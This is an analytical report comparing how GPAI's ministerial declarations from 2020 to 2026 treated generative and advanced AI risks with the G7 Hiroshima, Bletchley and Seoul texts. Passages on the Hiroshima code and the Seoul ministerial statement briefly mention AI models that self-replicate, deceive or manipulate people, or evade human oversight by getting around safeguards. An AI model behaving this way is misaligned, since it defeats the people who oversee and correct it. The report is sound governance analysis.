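# Generative and advanced AI risks in the ministerial declarations of the Global Partnership on AI, 2020 to 2026

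## The partnership and its first texts, 2020 to 2022

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an intergovernmental body in which governments and outside experts work together on the responsible development and use of AI. Fourteen countries and the European Union founded it in June 2020, and it now has 46 member countries plus the EU, according to the *About our work, partnerships and governance* page of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD has housed GPAI's secretariat from the beginning and merged its own AI policy work with the partnership in July 2024. In writing on EU law, "GPAI" often means "general-purpose AI" instead.

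GPAI's ministers have adopted four declarations. The official list, OECD's *GPAI Declarations*, includes one from Tokyo (November 2022), two from New Delhi (December 2023 and July 2024) and one from Belgrade (December 2024). It has no entry for the first two summits, Montreal in 2020 and Paris in 2021, so the record of ministers' joint statements on AI begins almost two and a half years after GPAI's launch. The closest equivalents from 2020 are a short statement by the founding governments and the speeches at Montreal.

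### Who decides, and what a declaration can do

Canada and France proposed the partnership. They issued a joint statement on AI in June 2018, and that December they announced a mandate for what they then called an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. G7 leaders acknowledged the proposal, by then renamed the Global Partnership on AI, at Biarritz in August 2019. In May 2020, G7 science and technology ministers agreed on the launch. These dates come from *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, a notice on the website of the French chamber of commerce in Singapore (FCC Singapore).

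The Council, made up of ministers or deputy ministers from every member, sets the direction and takes the final decisions. Below it, a steering committee of government and non-government members draws up the work plan. The Multistakeholder Experts Group does the research. According to GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), it brought together 100 to 150 people from science, industry, civil society, trade unions, international organisations and governments. They serve as individuals, unpaid, for about six to eight hours a month. Two centres of expertise, in Montreal and Paris, support them. The secretariat at the OECD prepares the Council's meetings and papers but is not involved in the substance of the experts' work.

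GPAI's ministerial declarations are not binding. Under its *Terms of Reference* (2022), which the Council approved in Tokyo on the day of its first declaration, membership creates no legally binding rights or obligations under domestic or international law. Ministers may issue public statements or recommendations "when appropriate", based on the experts' work. They can expel a member by a two-thirds vote for acting against the shared values, but the terms set no penalty for ignoring a declaration. Members also agreed that GPAI would focus on putting existing principles into practice "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy", and that it would not work on national defence.

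A GPAI declaration is therefore useful as a record of the concerns that governments were willing to endorse, though not an obvious source of new rules on powerful AI systems. Under the 2022 rules, a decision passed unless a member objected, in which case a two-thirds vote settled the matter. A topic's absence from the Tokyo text does not necessarily mean that one government vetoed it.

### The vocabulary

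"Trustworthy AI" is the OECD's umbrella term, taken from its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the source of the OECD AI Principles to which GPAI's members subscribe. Under these principles, trustworthy AI serves inclusive growth and well-being, respects human rights and democratic values, is transparent, is "robust, secure and safe", and has people who are accountable for it. The term has therefore included safety and risk from the start. Under the fourth principle, systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk", and those who build and run them should manage risk at each phase of a system's life.

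Generative AI, such as the models behind chatbots, produces text, images, code or other content. The OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system listed predictions, recommendations and decisions as outputs. The OECD added "content" to that list only in November 2023, to make clear that its AI principles also applied to generative systems.

The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in May 2023, uses "advanced AI systems" for the most capable systems, including generative AI and foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks). "Frontier AI" comes from the safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley that November. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) defines it as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, and some narrower systems that could cause harm.

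A fair comparison of GPAI's texts means looking for the same things in each one:

- the words "trustworthy", "safe" (or "safety") and "risk"
- the terms "generative AI", "advanced AI systems" and "frontier"
- the names of other international bodies and processes

The terms "advanced AI systems" and "frontier" gained their diplomatic meaning only in 2023, so their absence from earlier texts proves little. A better test for the 2020 and 2022 texts is whether governments described such systems, or dangers from them, under any name.

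### The founding statement and two summits without a declaration

GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 15 June, is four paragraphs long. In it, the fifteen founders promised to support the "responsible and human-centric development and use of AI", consistent with human rights and the democratic values in the OECD Recommendation. They gave the experts four themes: responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. In the short term, the experts were also to investigate how AI could help the world respond to and recover from COVID-19.

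The word "responsible" appears four times. The words "trustworthy", "safe" and "risk" are absent, although the founders cited an OECD text that contains all three.

The choice of word may be only a drafting habit, but "trustworthy" describes a system, while "responsible" describes the people around it. GPAI's own experts made much the same distinction two years later in the *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*. They rejected the idea that responsible AI means giving machines some kind of responsibility, and assigned that responsibility to the people and institutions that shape the tools. Drafters who start from responsible conduct have less reason to ask what a system might do when nobody intends harm.

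The speeches at the first summit, which Canada hosted online on 3 and 4 December 2020, fit that pattern. Trudeau (2020) began *Remarks by Prime Minister Justin Trudeau* with the pandemic and BlueDot, a Toronto company that had used AI to spot and track the spread of COVID-19 early on. He warned about technology in a single sentence, saying that innovation can solve problems but also has "the potential to create new challenges when left unchecked". The press gave the warning more prominence. CFJC Today's *Trudeau stresses digital tech's potential — and dangers — at global AI summit* (2020) led with the danger of "unbridled digital technology" and linked the summit to growing concern over data privacy, built-in bias and the use of AI in war.

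In *Remarks by President Emmanuel Macron*, France's president named four "negative externalities" that were already hindering progress: mass surveillance, discrimination, cyber crime and disinformation (Macron, 2020). He added that without safeguards, technology can weaken democracy and threaten universal values. As a remedy, he pointed to the experts' work on algorithmic bias, misuse of data and the governance of algorithms.

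Neither leader treated highly capable systems as a danger in their own right. The serious harms listed were ones that people were already causing with digital technology, or that biased systems were causing to particular groups. Disinformation in particular would return as a concern once generative models became common.

Neither the Montreal nor the Paris meeting seems to have produced any other kind of agreed ministerial text. Canadian Manufacturing's *Canada concludes plenary of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2020) reports that 14 ministerial-level participants from nine countries attended in Montreal, a small group to issue a ministerial declaration. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, described the Council's first meeting in a notice that survives as India Education Diary's *UNESCO joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as observer*.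 The notice's main news was UNESCO's new observer status and the upcoming entry of Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain.

Representatives of 18 member countries and the EU attended the Paris summit on 11 November 2021. The main formal event described in the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne attends the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Paris Summit* (2021) is the handover of the Council chair from Canada to France. None of the three accounts mentions a joint text. An obscure communiqué may exist, but the Canadian government would have had good reason to publicize one as its chairmanship ended.

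### Tokyo, November 2022

Ministers met in Tokyo on 21 and 22 November 2022 and adopted the first declaration on the OECD's list. Nine of its thirteen numbered paragraphs concern the partnership's own affairs: new members, money for projects, relations with the OECD and UNESCO, the work plan, and the next chair (GPAI, 2022).

Three paragraphs deal with values and with AI itself. Ministers reaffirmed their commitment to the OECD AI Principles, which they described as promoting "trustworthy, responsible and sustainable use" of AI, and affirmed human-centred values and democracy. They also opposed "unlawful and irresponsible use of artificial intelligence and other technologies" that conflicts with their shared values. This was the closest they came to naming a danger, and they gave no example. Macron had been much more concrete two years earlier. As in 2020, the concern was how people use the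 technology.

| Wording | OECD Recommendation, May 2019 | Founders' statement, June 2020 | Tokyo declaration, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trustworthy" | throughout | no | once |
| "safe" or "safety" | yes | no | no |
| "risk" | yes | no | no |
| "generative AI" | no | no | no |
| "advanced AI systems" | no | no | no |
| "frontier" | no | no | no |
| Other international bodies and processes | UNESCO, EU, Council of Europe, the planned International Panel on AI (in the background note) | OECD | OECD, UNESCO |

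The ministers wrote nothing about safety in Tokyo, but the blanks for "safe" and "risk" don't mean they had no commitment to it. They reaffirmed the OECD principles, which include passages on safety and risk management. They did so again that day when they approved the new Terms of Reference, which reproduce the principles word for word in an annex.

The 2022 declaration does not cover generative AI even indirectly through the OECD principles, which did not yet mention it. The ministers adopted their text eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when the public had barely encountered the technology, but the timing does not seem to fully explain the omission.

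GPAI's own experts raised the risks of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in their 2022 report. It lists the "Societal implications of Foundational Models" among its priorities for future work and cites large language models as an example. The experts acknowledged that these models had shown impressive capabilities, but called them "very opaque" and "weakly controllable" and warned that malicious users could employ them in misinformation campaigns and criminal fraud. Companies were doing the vast majority of the technical research because of the computing power it requires, and the models raised unsettled questions of liability and intellectual property. The experts also noted that AI had moved quickly from narrow, repetitive tasks to models that could write code and text or win art competitions, while legislation could take many years.

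The worry about "weakly controllable" systems concerns the system itself as well as its user, unlike any worry in the ministers' texts or the Montreal speeches. The experts in the Responsible AI working group were well placed to raise it, as that year they included Yoshua Bengio of the Montreal institute Mila, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind.

But GPAI's experts did not press this warning very hard, and their report gave the ministers in Tokyo very little to adopt on large models. The discussion fills a few paragraphs of a report of about fifty pages. None of the twelve recommendations to member governments is about foundation models. The nearest is the eighth, that members should "consider the merits" of either a formal regulatory framework for AI or industry guidelines. No project in the proposed work plan for 2023 was about these models either. The experts responded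 to them by proposing work on more agile regulation, beginning with a project on regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled settings where developers can try out new technology before general rules apply.

GPAI's ministers did not take up the warning. They welcomed the experts' contributions but only took note of their recommendations "on ongoing AI trends and topics to be considered by GPAI". In diplomatic usage, taking note of something means acknowledging it without endorsing it. The experts had complained of a weak connection to governments. They reminded members that Macron had told them in Paris that leaders were counting on them and would then decide on collective rules, and they made a closer working relationship with governments their overarching priority for 2023.

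## The New Delhi declaration of December 2023 and the Hiroshima and Bletchley texts

When GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi in December 2023, they had far more texts to borrow from than at their Tokyo meeting a year earlier. Between April and November, the G7 and then the governments at Bletchley had agreed on names for the new systems and lists of dangers, and the G7 had also agreed on a code of conduct for developers. GPAI's ministers followed the G7's wording closely in places but took very little of what was distinctive about the Bletchley text.

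### From "generative AI" to "advanced AI systems"

The G7's digital and technology ministers met in Takasaki, Japan, on 29 and 30 April, five months after ChatGPT's public release. The Japan Times (2023) reported that rules for such tools were becoming a pressing issue for governments, but only one of the 59 paragraphs in the meeting's declaration is about generative AI. In that paragraph, the ministers proposed to take stock of the technology "in the near term" and to hold talks on governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use (G7 digital ministers, 2023). They wanted the OECD to consider analysing the impact of policy, and GPAI to "conduct relevant practical projects".

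That division of labour lasted all year. At their Hiroshima summit on 20 May, G7 leaders (2023) repeated it almost word for word, changing "in the near term" to "immediately", and told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 working group that would discuss generative AI by the end of the year "in cooperation with the OECD and GPAI". The suggested topics were the same as in April, and none concerned weapons, cyberattacks or systems that people cannot control.

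The G7 ministers changed their vocabulary when they met online on 7 September, with the OECD and GPAI as partners. Their subject was now the wider one of "advanced AI systems", and they committed themselves to "safe, secure, and trustworthy advanced AI systems" (G7 ministers, 2023). In April they had used those three adjectives together only once, in a passage about the metaverse. The United States also used the three adjectives in the title of an executive order on AI that autumn.

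The ministers also summarised a report that the OECD had compiled for them over the summer. The report identified six main areas of concern across the G7: transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy and personal data, fairness, and "security and safety". GPAI's ministers produced a very similar list three months later.

### The Hiroshima principles and code of conduct

On 30 October, the G7 leaders (2023) issued a three-paragraph statement welcoming two documents for organisations that develop advanced AI. One of them, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, contains eleven principles. Under these, developers should test for risks before and after release, watch for misuse, publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make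 up a trained model). Where feasible, they should also help users recognise AI-generated content.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has the same eleven headings with more detail under each. It is voluntary. Its most important addition is a list of seven kinds of risk that developers should consider when they test:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
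- offensive cyber capabilities
- dangers to health and safety, including interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of the law, including privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- a chain reaction that could affect an entire city or community

The governments discussed copyright and disinformation in the spring and later asked companies to test for self-replication. They didn't rank the seven risks or say how likely any of them was.

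GPAI played a modest part. The G7 promised to consult GPAI, the OECD and others on tools for monitoring whether developers follow the code, an idea that later became a reporting framework. The leaders also told their ministers to work with GPAI and the OECD to complete a wider policy framework by the end of the year. The ministers completed it on 1 December, with GPAI attending as a "knowledge partner". The G7 ministers (2023) extended the eleven principles to everyone who builds or uses advanced AI, as far as each principle applies, and added a twelfth on trustworthy and responsible use. They again gave GPAI a role in projects.

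### Bletchley and the language of catastrophe

Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, two days after the G7 leaders' statement. The declaration covers familiar harms such as bias, breaches of privacy and deceptive content, but it is mainly about the safety of frontier AI.

The governments said that "substantial risks" could come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might act in ways its makers did not want and could not easily correct. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems amplifying disinformation. In the text published by the UK Government, they warned of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They wrote that the problem arose partly because people do not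 fully understand what these models can do and so find it hard to predict.

This is a claim about what could happen, with no estimate of how likely it is. But GPAI ministers had never put anything like it in a joint text. The partnership's nearest precedent was its experts' 2022 warning that large models were "weakly controllable".

The Bletchley Declaration does not name GPAI and refers only to "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives". The UK government listed GPAI among the multilateral organisations attending the summit. Its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the fullest account of how participants saw GPAI. Britain and others commended GPAI for applied research and practical work, and welcomed India's coming chairmanship and the December summit in New Delhi.

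The new work on frontier risk was set up outside GPAI. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to test models and commissioned a scientific report on frontier AI, led by Yoshua Bengio, who had been a GPAI expert a year earlier. Participants noted that the report could complement the work of GPAI, the OECD and a UN advisory body. South Korea and France were to host the next safety summits.

### What ministers adopted in New Delhi

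GPAI's Council approved its declaration on 13 December. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's minister of state for IT, told reporters the members had adopted it unanimously after a four-and-a-half-hour meeting, according to Rediff's *Global AI Partnership Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023).

The wording of GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) differs clearly from that used in Tokyo. Its fourteen paragraphs use "trustworthy" seven times, "risk" five times, and "safe", "safety", "generative AI" and "advanced AI systems" once each. Ministers had used "trustworthy" once in Tokyo, but the other terms were new to GPAI's declarations. The 2023 text does not use "frontier".

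In paragraph 3, ministers promised to keep working "within our respective jurisdictions to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". Each government could choose its own means, which could include regulations, policies and standards, "as appropriate". The three adjectives are more likely to have come from the G7 than from Washington, because ministers used more of the G7's language three paragraphs later. Bletchley is an unlikely source because the governments there had written of "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible AI that is safe", without "secure".

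Paragraph 6 is the most important one for generative and advanced AI. Ministers recognised "the rapid pace of improvement in advanced AI systems", where the G7 ministers had written in September of the "rapid pace of improvement in these technologies". They began with the benefits, which were growth, innovation and jobs. Then they listed their concerns:

- disinformation and other false information
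- unemployment
- AI that is opaque or unfair
- weak protection for personal data and intellectual property
- threats to human rights and democratic values

The New Delhi declaration includes five of the six concerns in the G7's September summary, leaving out "security and safety". It does mention safety in paragraph 3 and again in paragraph 8, where ministers supported risk management frameworks and "robust protection of rights, safety, and security". But it never describes what an unsafe advanced system might do.

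The New Delhi declaration lists unemployment as a risk, but neither the Hiroshima code nor the Bletchley Declaration does. The Bletchley Declaration mentions employment as one of the areas where AI is already in use. Unemployment may be on the New Delhi list because the future of work had been one of GPAI's four themes since 2020.

The paragraph ends with the only mention of generative AI in any of GPAI's four declarations. Ministers stressed the partnership's "pivotal role in addressing contemporary AI issues, including generative AI" through applied projects, but did not link generative AI to any particular danger.

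| Risk or concern | Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | GPAI declaration, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | yes | yes | yes |
| Bias or unfairness | yes | yes | yes |
| Lack of transparency | yes | yes | yes |
| Privacy and personal data | yes | yes | yes |
| Human rights | yes | yes | yes |
| Democratic values | yes | no | yes |
| Intellectual property | yes | no | yes |
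| Unemployment | no | no | yes |
| Deliberate misuse | yes, including terrorism and crime | yes | no |
| Cyberattacks | yes | yes | no |
| Weapons or biotechnology | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | biotechnology | no |
| Critical infrastructure | yes | no | no |
| Loss of control | models that copy themselves or train others | "issues of control" | no |
| Very large-scale harm | chain reactions affecting a whole city | "catastrophic" harm | no |

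The lower part of the table shows that the New Delhi declaration left out weapons, cyberattacks and self-replicating models. All three were in the G7's own code, so GPAI's ministers did not simply side with the G7 against Bletchley, though a preference for the G7's vocabulary would explain why they avoided the word "frontier". They also dropped the opposition to "unlawful and irresponsible use" of AI that they had included in Tokyo.

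Some accounts overstated the declaration's ambition. *Unanimous Adoption of New Delhi Declaration on AI*, a summary by the Indian non-profit CyberPeace, says members committed to using GPAI to establish a worldwide structure for AI safety and trust. The declaration contains no such commitment. The closest passages are general support for "governance mechanisms" in paragraph 8 and the aim, in paragraph 13, of making GPAI a "nodal initiative" in global cooperation on AI innovation and governance.

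### The ambiguity in paragraph 12

Ministers named the year's other AI texts only in paragraph 12, and its grammar is unclear. They acknowledged "GPAI's contribution to the G7 leaders' statement" on the Hiroshima process, then, after a comma, listed the Bletchley Declaration and the declaration that G20 leaders had adopted in New Delhi. They described all of these as "steps towards working together".

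Ministers may have meant that GPAI contributed to the G7 statement, the Bletchley Declaration and the G20 declaration. On a narrower reading, they acknowledged GPAI's contribution only to the G7 statement and listed the other two texts as separate steps. The plural "steps" fits the narrower reading slightly better, but ministerial declarations are rarely drafted precisely enough for that to settle the question.

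GPAI's involvement in the Hiroshima process is well documented. G7 leaders asked for its cooperation in May and October 2023, and it took part in the ministers' meetings in September and December. Its influence on the leaders' statement is less clear, since the G7 did not say which ideas came from whom. GPAI also attended the Bletchley summit, and participants praised its practical work, but neither the signatories nor the British chair credited it with any part in the declaration. GPAI's ministers gave no example of a contribution to the G20 text either, and India, which chaired the G20 that year, had an obvious reason to want that text on the list.

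So the narrow reading is more likely, and paragraph 12 is poor evidence that GPAI helped to write the Bletchley Declaration. On either reading, ministers only acknowledged the Bletchley text, whereas they declared an "unwavering commitment" to the OECD principles.

The New Delhi declaration did borrow one phrase from the Bletchley text. At Bletchley, governments had resolved to work together "in an inclusive manner" towards AI "that is safe, and supports the good of all". GPAI's ministers also wanted inclusive cooperation, aimed at "trustworthy AI that supports the good of all". They left out "that is safe", which may well have been ordinary trimming, since "safe" already appears in paragraph 3.

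### The same governments, a different text

GPAI and the group that agreed the Bletchley Declaration each had 29 members at the time, counting the EU. Eighteen belonged to both, including the EU, India and all seven G7 countries. These governments had accepted the language about catastrophic harm and control only six weeks before New Delhi, so it is unlikely that they had all changed their minds.

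The most important difference in membership was China, which joined the Bletchley Declaration but was not a GPAI member, as IMPRI's *GPAI New Delhi AI Declaration*, a commentary from an Indian research institute, points out. Bletchley also brought in Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, among others. The Bletchley text used stronger language on danger than the GPAI declaration, even though GPAI was smaller and built on shared democratic values. China's presence may be one reason the Bletchley text mentions human rights but not democratic values, while GPAI's ministers mentioned both.

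New Zealand was in the reverse position. It had helped to found GPAI but joined the Bletchley Declaration only in October 2024.

Neither GPAI nor its members explained why the severe risks were missing from the New Delhi text. The best explanation is probably the division of labour that the G7 had set in April. Governments that wanted to discuss catastrophic risk had just created a series of summits for it, and they valued GPAI for applied work. GPAI's rules also discouraged it from developing high-level norms. The declaration was mainly about GPAI's projects, so there was little need for a paragraph on loss of control.

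India's priorities as host are consistent with this. Ministers supported its plan to widen access to computing power, data and algorithms, and made sustainable agriculture a new theme for the partnership. For countries with little AI infrastructure, the pressing problem was getting the technology. The omission still matters, because ministers had set out to name the risks of advanced AI but left out the most serious ones.

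### The projects behind paragraph 6

Ministers had assigned generative AI to applied projects, so those projects are the best measure of what paragraph 6 achieved. The most prominent, the Global Challenge to Build Trust in the Age of Generative AI, was already under way. It was to be an open international competition for ways to maintain trust in information when, in the words of the OECD's *A Global Challenge to Build Trust* (2023), it is "increasingly difficult to distinguish fact from fiction". The OECD designed the competition with AI Commons, a non-profit, and VDE, a large European engineering association. GPAI joined as a partner, along with UNESCO, the Inter-American Development Bank and the standards arm of the engineering body IEEE.

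The challenge grew out of the G7's request for practical projects, according to The Innovator, which cites an OECD statement of 19 July. In September, G7 ministers expected it to start later in the year. By 1 December they were describing it as a way to "put forth and test innovative ideas" against disinformation. They hoped their joint projects would help evaluate, in particular, tools that let users trace where content came from and labels that tell them AI produced it.

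The organisers' aims later shifted. AI Commons' *Trust in the age of Generative AI* still gives the purpose as building trust and countering disinformation. AI Commons' *What would an AI system have to demonstrate to be trusted?*, which calls the work the Global Trust Challenge, describes the aim as working out what evidence an AI system must produce before people are justified in trusting it. That question is worthwhile, but the G7 had asked a different one. Public accounts of the challenge cover its aims and partners in much more detail than its results, and it is hard to identify a tested tool against disinformation that came out of it.

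The G7 ministers had also welcomed generative AI projects at a new GPAI centre in Tokyo. The centre later opened and, in May 2025, held a two-day workshop for more than 170 people from GPAI's expert community and beyond, according to the OECD's *Advancing human-centric AI* (2025).

The project closest to the missing half of the table was Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE), from the experts' work plan for 2024. It was framed around the goals of the Hiroshima process and aligned with the commitments made at Bletchley and at the following summit in Seoul. Its first part covered how to check the technical trustworthiness of models and their handling of data. The second, "Mapping AGI Safety Solutions", was about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks, which GPAI's ministers had not mentioned. The OECD published the *GPAI SAFE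 project report* (2025) in September 2025, 21 months after the New Delhi summit, with a disclaimer that the views in it were the authors' own.

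## The New Delhi declaration of July 2024 and the merger with the OECD's AI work

GPAI's ministers returned to New Delhi on 3 July 2024 mainly to settle the partnership's future, because the agreement for the OECD to host its secretariat had expired three days earlier. About half of the nineteen paragraphs they adopted in the *2024 GPAI New Delhi Declaration* (GPAI, 2024) are about merging with the OECD's AI work. The second paragraph is the fullest statement on risk that GPAI's ministers have made.

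The New Delhi declaration had no more legal force than the earlier declarations. EU member states approved it only on 26 July, and the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2024) classes it and its annex as "non-binding instruments".

### A longer list of risks

In December 2023, ministers expressed their concerns in one sentence of a paragraph that began with the benefits of advanced AI. In July 2024, they gave the risks a separate paragraph and attributed them to "AI systems, particularly advanced AI systems".

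| Concern | December 2023 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | only as things to protect, in a later paragraph | yes |
| Malicious use | no | yes |
| Disinformation | yes | yes |
| Bias | only as lack of "fairness" | "harmful biases leading to discrimination" |
| Lack of transparency | yes | yes |
| Intellectual property and personal data | yes | yes |
| Human rights and democratic values | yes | yes |
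| Children's wellbeing | no | yes |
| Environmental sustainability | no | yes |
| Unequal access | a need for "equitable access to resources" | "widening digital divides" and no "level playing field" |
| Work | "unemployment" | "transforming the future of work" |
| Weapons | no | no |
| Loss of control | no | no |

The table lists the most important additions first: safety and security, and malicious use. Ministers gave no examples of either. "Safety" could refer to the risk from a faulty diagnostic tool or from a model that helps someone make a pathogen, so a government worried about only one of these could sign without accepting the other.

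The 2024 declaration also refers to risks "posed" by AI systems themselves, whereas the 2023 declaration attributed the risks to the "development, deployment, and use" of the technology. The 2024 wording is closer to the experts' 2022 concern about "weakly controllable" models, though the change may only reflect a drafter's preference.

The July 2024 declaration dropped the term "generative AI" but still covered the subject under "advanced AI systems" and kept disinformation on its list of risks. The practical loss was in assigned work. In 2023 the term had come with a task for GPAI's applied projects, but in July 2024 ministers gave the partnership no particular work on any of the risks they listed. They also replaced "unemployment" with the much milder "transforming the future of work", which is an odd entry in a list of risks.

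Word counts would be misleading here. Ministers used "risk" three times, down from five, and "trustworthy" five times, down from seven. They used "safe" four times, up from one, mostly in the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". "Advanced AI systems" again appears once, and "frontier" does not appear.

### Six weeks after Seoul

Many of the same governments had just agreed on far more specific language at the Seoul summit, the follow-up to Bletchley, on 21 and 22 May 2024. The summit produced two main texts, one from leaders and one from ministers.

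The leaders' text, the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), came from ten countries and the EU, all founding members of GPAI. It describes harms in less detail than GPAI's text, referring to "the broad range of risks from AI" without listing them. The leaders were more precise about who should act. They recognised the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI, noted a set of safety commitments for them, and backed the new AI safety institutes. They also supported implementing the G7's Hiroshima code. GPAI appears once, at the end of a list of international initiatives the leaders wanted to engage with.

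The severe risks appear in the ministers' text of the following day, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). In it, 27 countries and the EU recognised that frontier models could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in obtaining chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised that a model might evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by replicating and adapting without human approval. They planned to define thresholds at which such risks would become severe without mitigation, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

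India, which chaired GPAI, joined that statement, as did every other founding member except Slovenia. Six weeks later, in New Delhi, ministers condensed all of this into "safety and security and potential malicious uses". The governments that had joined the statement knew about the issue and had been willing to sign such language elsewhere. As in 2023, the most likely explanation for the omission is that governments regarded severe risks as a matter for the safety summits.

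### From a "contribution" to "synergies"

Paragraph 17 fits that explanation. In it, ministers wrote that the partnership could help in "promoting synergies" with other initiatives, and named the G20, the G7 and its Hiroshima process, the Council of Europe, and the summits at Bletchley, Seoul and, in 2025, Paris.

In December 2023 the ministers had referred to past work, in an ambiguous line about "GPAI's contribution". In July 2024 they wrote about future work and claimed no credit, which was more modest and more accurate.

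Ministers also named the summits but not the agreements governments had reached there. The New Delhi declaration omits the Bletchley Declaration, which ministers had cited by title in 2023, along with both Seoul texts and the G7's code of conduct. Ministers listed more safety processes than ever before, but they could seek synergies with the summits without endorsing their conclusions. Paragraph 17 therefore does not bring the severe risks discussed at the summits into the declaration.

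### The merger and its terms

The merger began when members could not agree on a replacement for the agreement between Canada, France and the OECD on hosting the secretariat, which was due to end in December 2023. They extended the existing agreement by six months and set up a working group, initially of 18 members, to find a permanent arrangement. The group offered a choice between keeping GPAI's structure but moving the secretariat out of the OECD, and creating a joint body with the OECD under GPAI's name. GPAI's Executive Council chose the joint body on 7 March 2024. The concept note annexed to the declaration, *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (GPAI, 2024), gives this history.

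The merged partnership brought together 44 countries, according to *GPAI and OECD unite to advance coordinated international efforts for trustworthy AI* (OECD, 2024). They included all 38 OECD members, 16 of which had not belonged to GPAI, and six GPAI members from outside the OECD (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore).

The main terms in the concept note were:

- **Equal footing:** members have the same rights in every discussion and decision, whether or not they belong to the OECD.
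- **Rules:** the partnership follows the OECD's rules of procedure, and its budget forms part of the OECD's.
- **Fees:** members that do not pay into the OECD's core budget owe EUR 20,000 a year, where GPAI members had been paying EUR 54,000.
- **New members:** countries can join if all existing members agree and they commit to the values in the OECD Recommendation.
- **Experts:** GPAI's expert group and the OECD's own network become a single community.

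Brookings' commentary *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) gives three reasons why GPAI needed rescuing. First, Canada and France had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership, and other members felt little ownership of it because the two countries' centres ran the substantive work. Second, funding was unreliable, partly because governments find it very hard to fund another government's research centre. Third, the experts thought they were there to shape policy, while the United States and some large European countries insisted from the start that GPAI should only help carry it out. This disagreement helps to explain why ministers responded so little to the experts' 2022 warning about large models.

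The merger is hard to reconcile with the December 2023 declaration, in which ministers reaffirmed their "dedication to strengthening GPAI's independent and unique identity". Less than three months later, the Executive Council turned down the option that would have put the secretariat outside the OECD. The July text is carefully worded on this point. In paragraph 6, ministers "reaffirm" their commitment to a diverse membership, but they only "recognise" the earlier declaration, "where we stated our dedication" to an independent identity, without renewing that commitment.

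Governments described the outcome differently at home. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources said that members supported integrating GPAI "into the OECD structure". In India, Firstpost's *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea, and others back India's bid* (2024) reported that the government was trying to make GPAI the leading authority on AI, including its regulation, and planned to reach 65 countries by the following February. The Australian description is closer to the documents. GPAI kept its name, its ministerial Council and formal equality among members, which India had good reason to want, but its staff, procedures and budget are the OECD's. The declaration does not make GPAI a regulator, and its membership is still well short of 65.

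Two of the new rules affect what GPAI can say about risk. First, the Plenary, the members' main working body, decides by consensus. The 2022 rules allowed a two-thirds vote to settle an objection, but the concept note does not carry this over, so a single government has more power to keep a subject out. Second, the Plenary must approve anything published under the GPAI name. Experts can pursue other projects under an "affiliated" brand, but these get no money from the partnership's budget, and members must first have three weeks to comment.

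### What the OECD changed in its principles

Ministers founded the new partnership "on the basis of the OECD Recommendation", and the OECD had revised that text on 3 May 2024, two months before they met. The revision responded to "general-purpose and generative AI", according to the announcement by OECD (2024), *OECD updates AI Principles to stay abreast of rapid technological developments*. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, compared the old and new versions and identified three new provisions:

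- Those who build and run AI should address "misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI", while respecting freedom of expression.
- Where technically feasible, there should be mechanisms to strengthen the integrity of information.
- There should be mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm or "exhibit undesired behaviour".

The OECD also changed existing provisions. Safeguards should now cover misuse, whether intentional or not, and uses outside a system's intended purpose. The safety principle now mentions security risks as well as safety risks. The OECD moved the passage on risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle, and the risks listed there now include "harmful bias", intellectual property and labour rights. The text also explicitly mentions environmental sustainability.

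Several of these changes match what GPAI's ministers added in July: misuse, harmful bias, the environment, and security alongside safety. The revised principles are therefore a likely source for the longer list, although children's wellbeing must have come from elsewhere.

The *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2024) proposed the provision on overriding systems "in light of discussions on potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems", which it identified as a key topic at the Bletchley summit. GPAI's ministers never included this concern in a declaration, but it led to a change in the principles on which they based their partnership.

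### Does the reference to the principles cover these risks?

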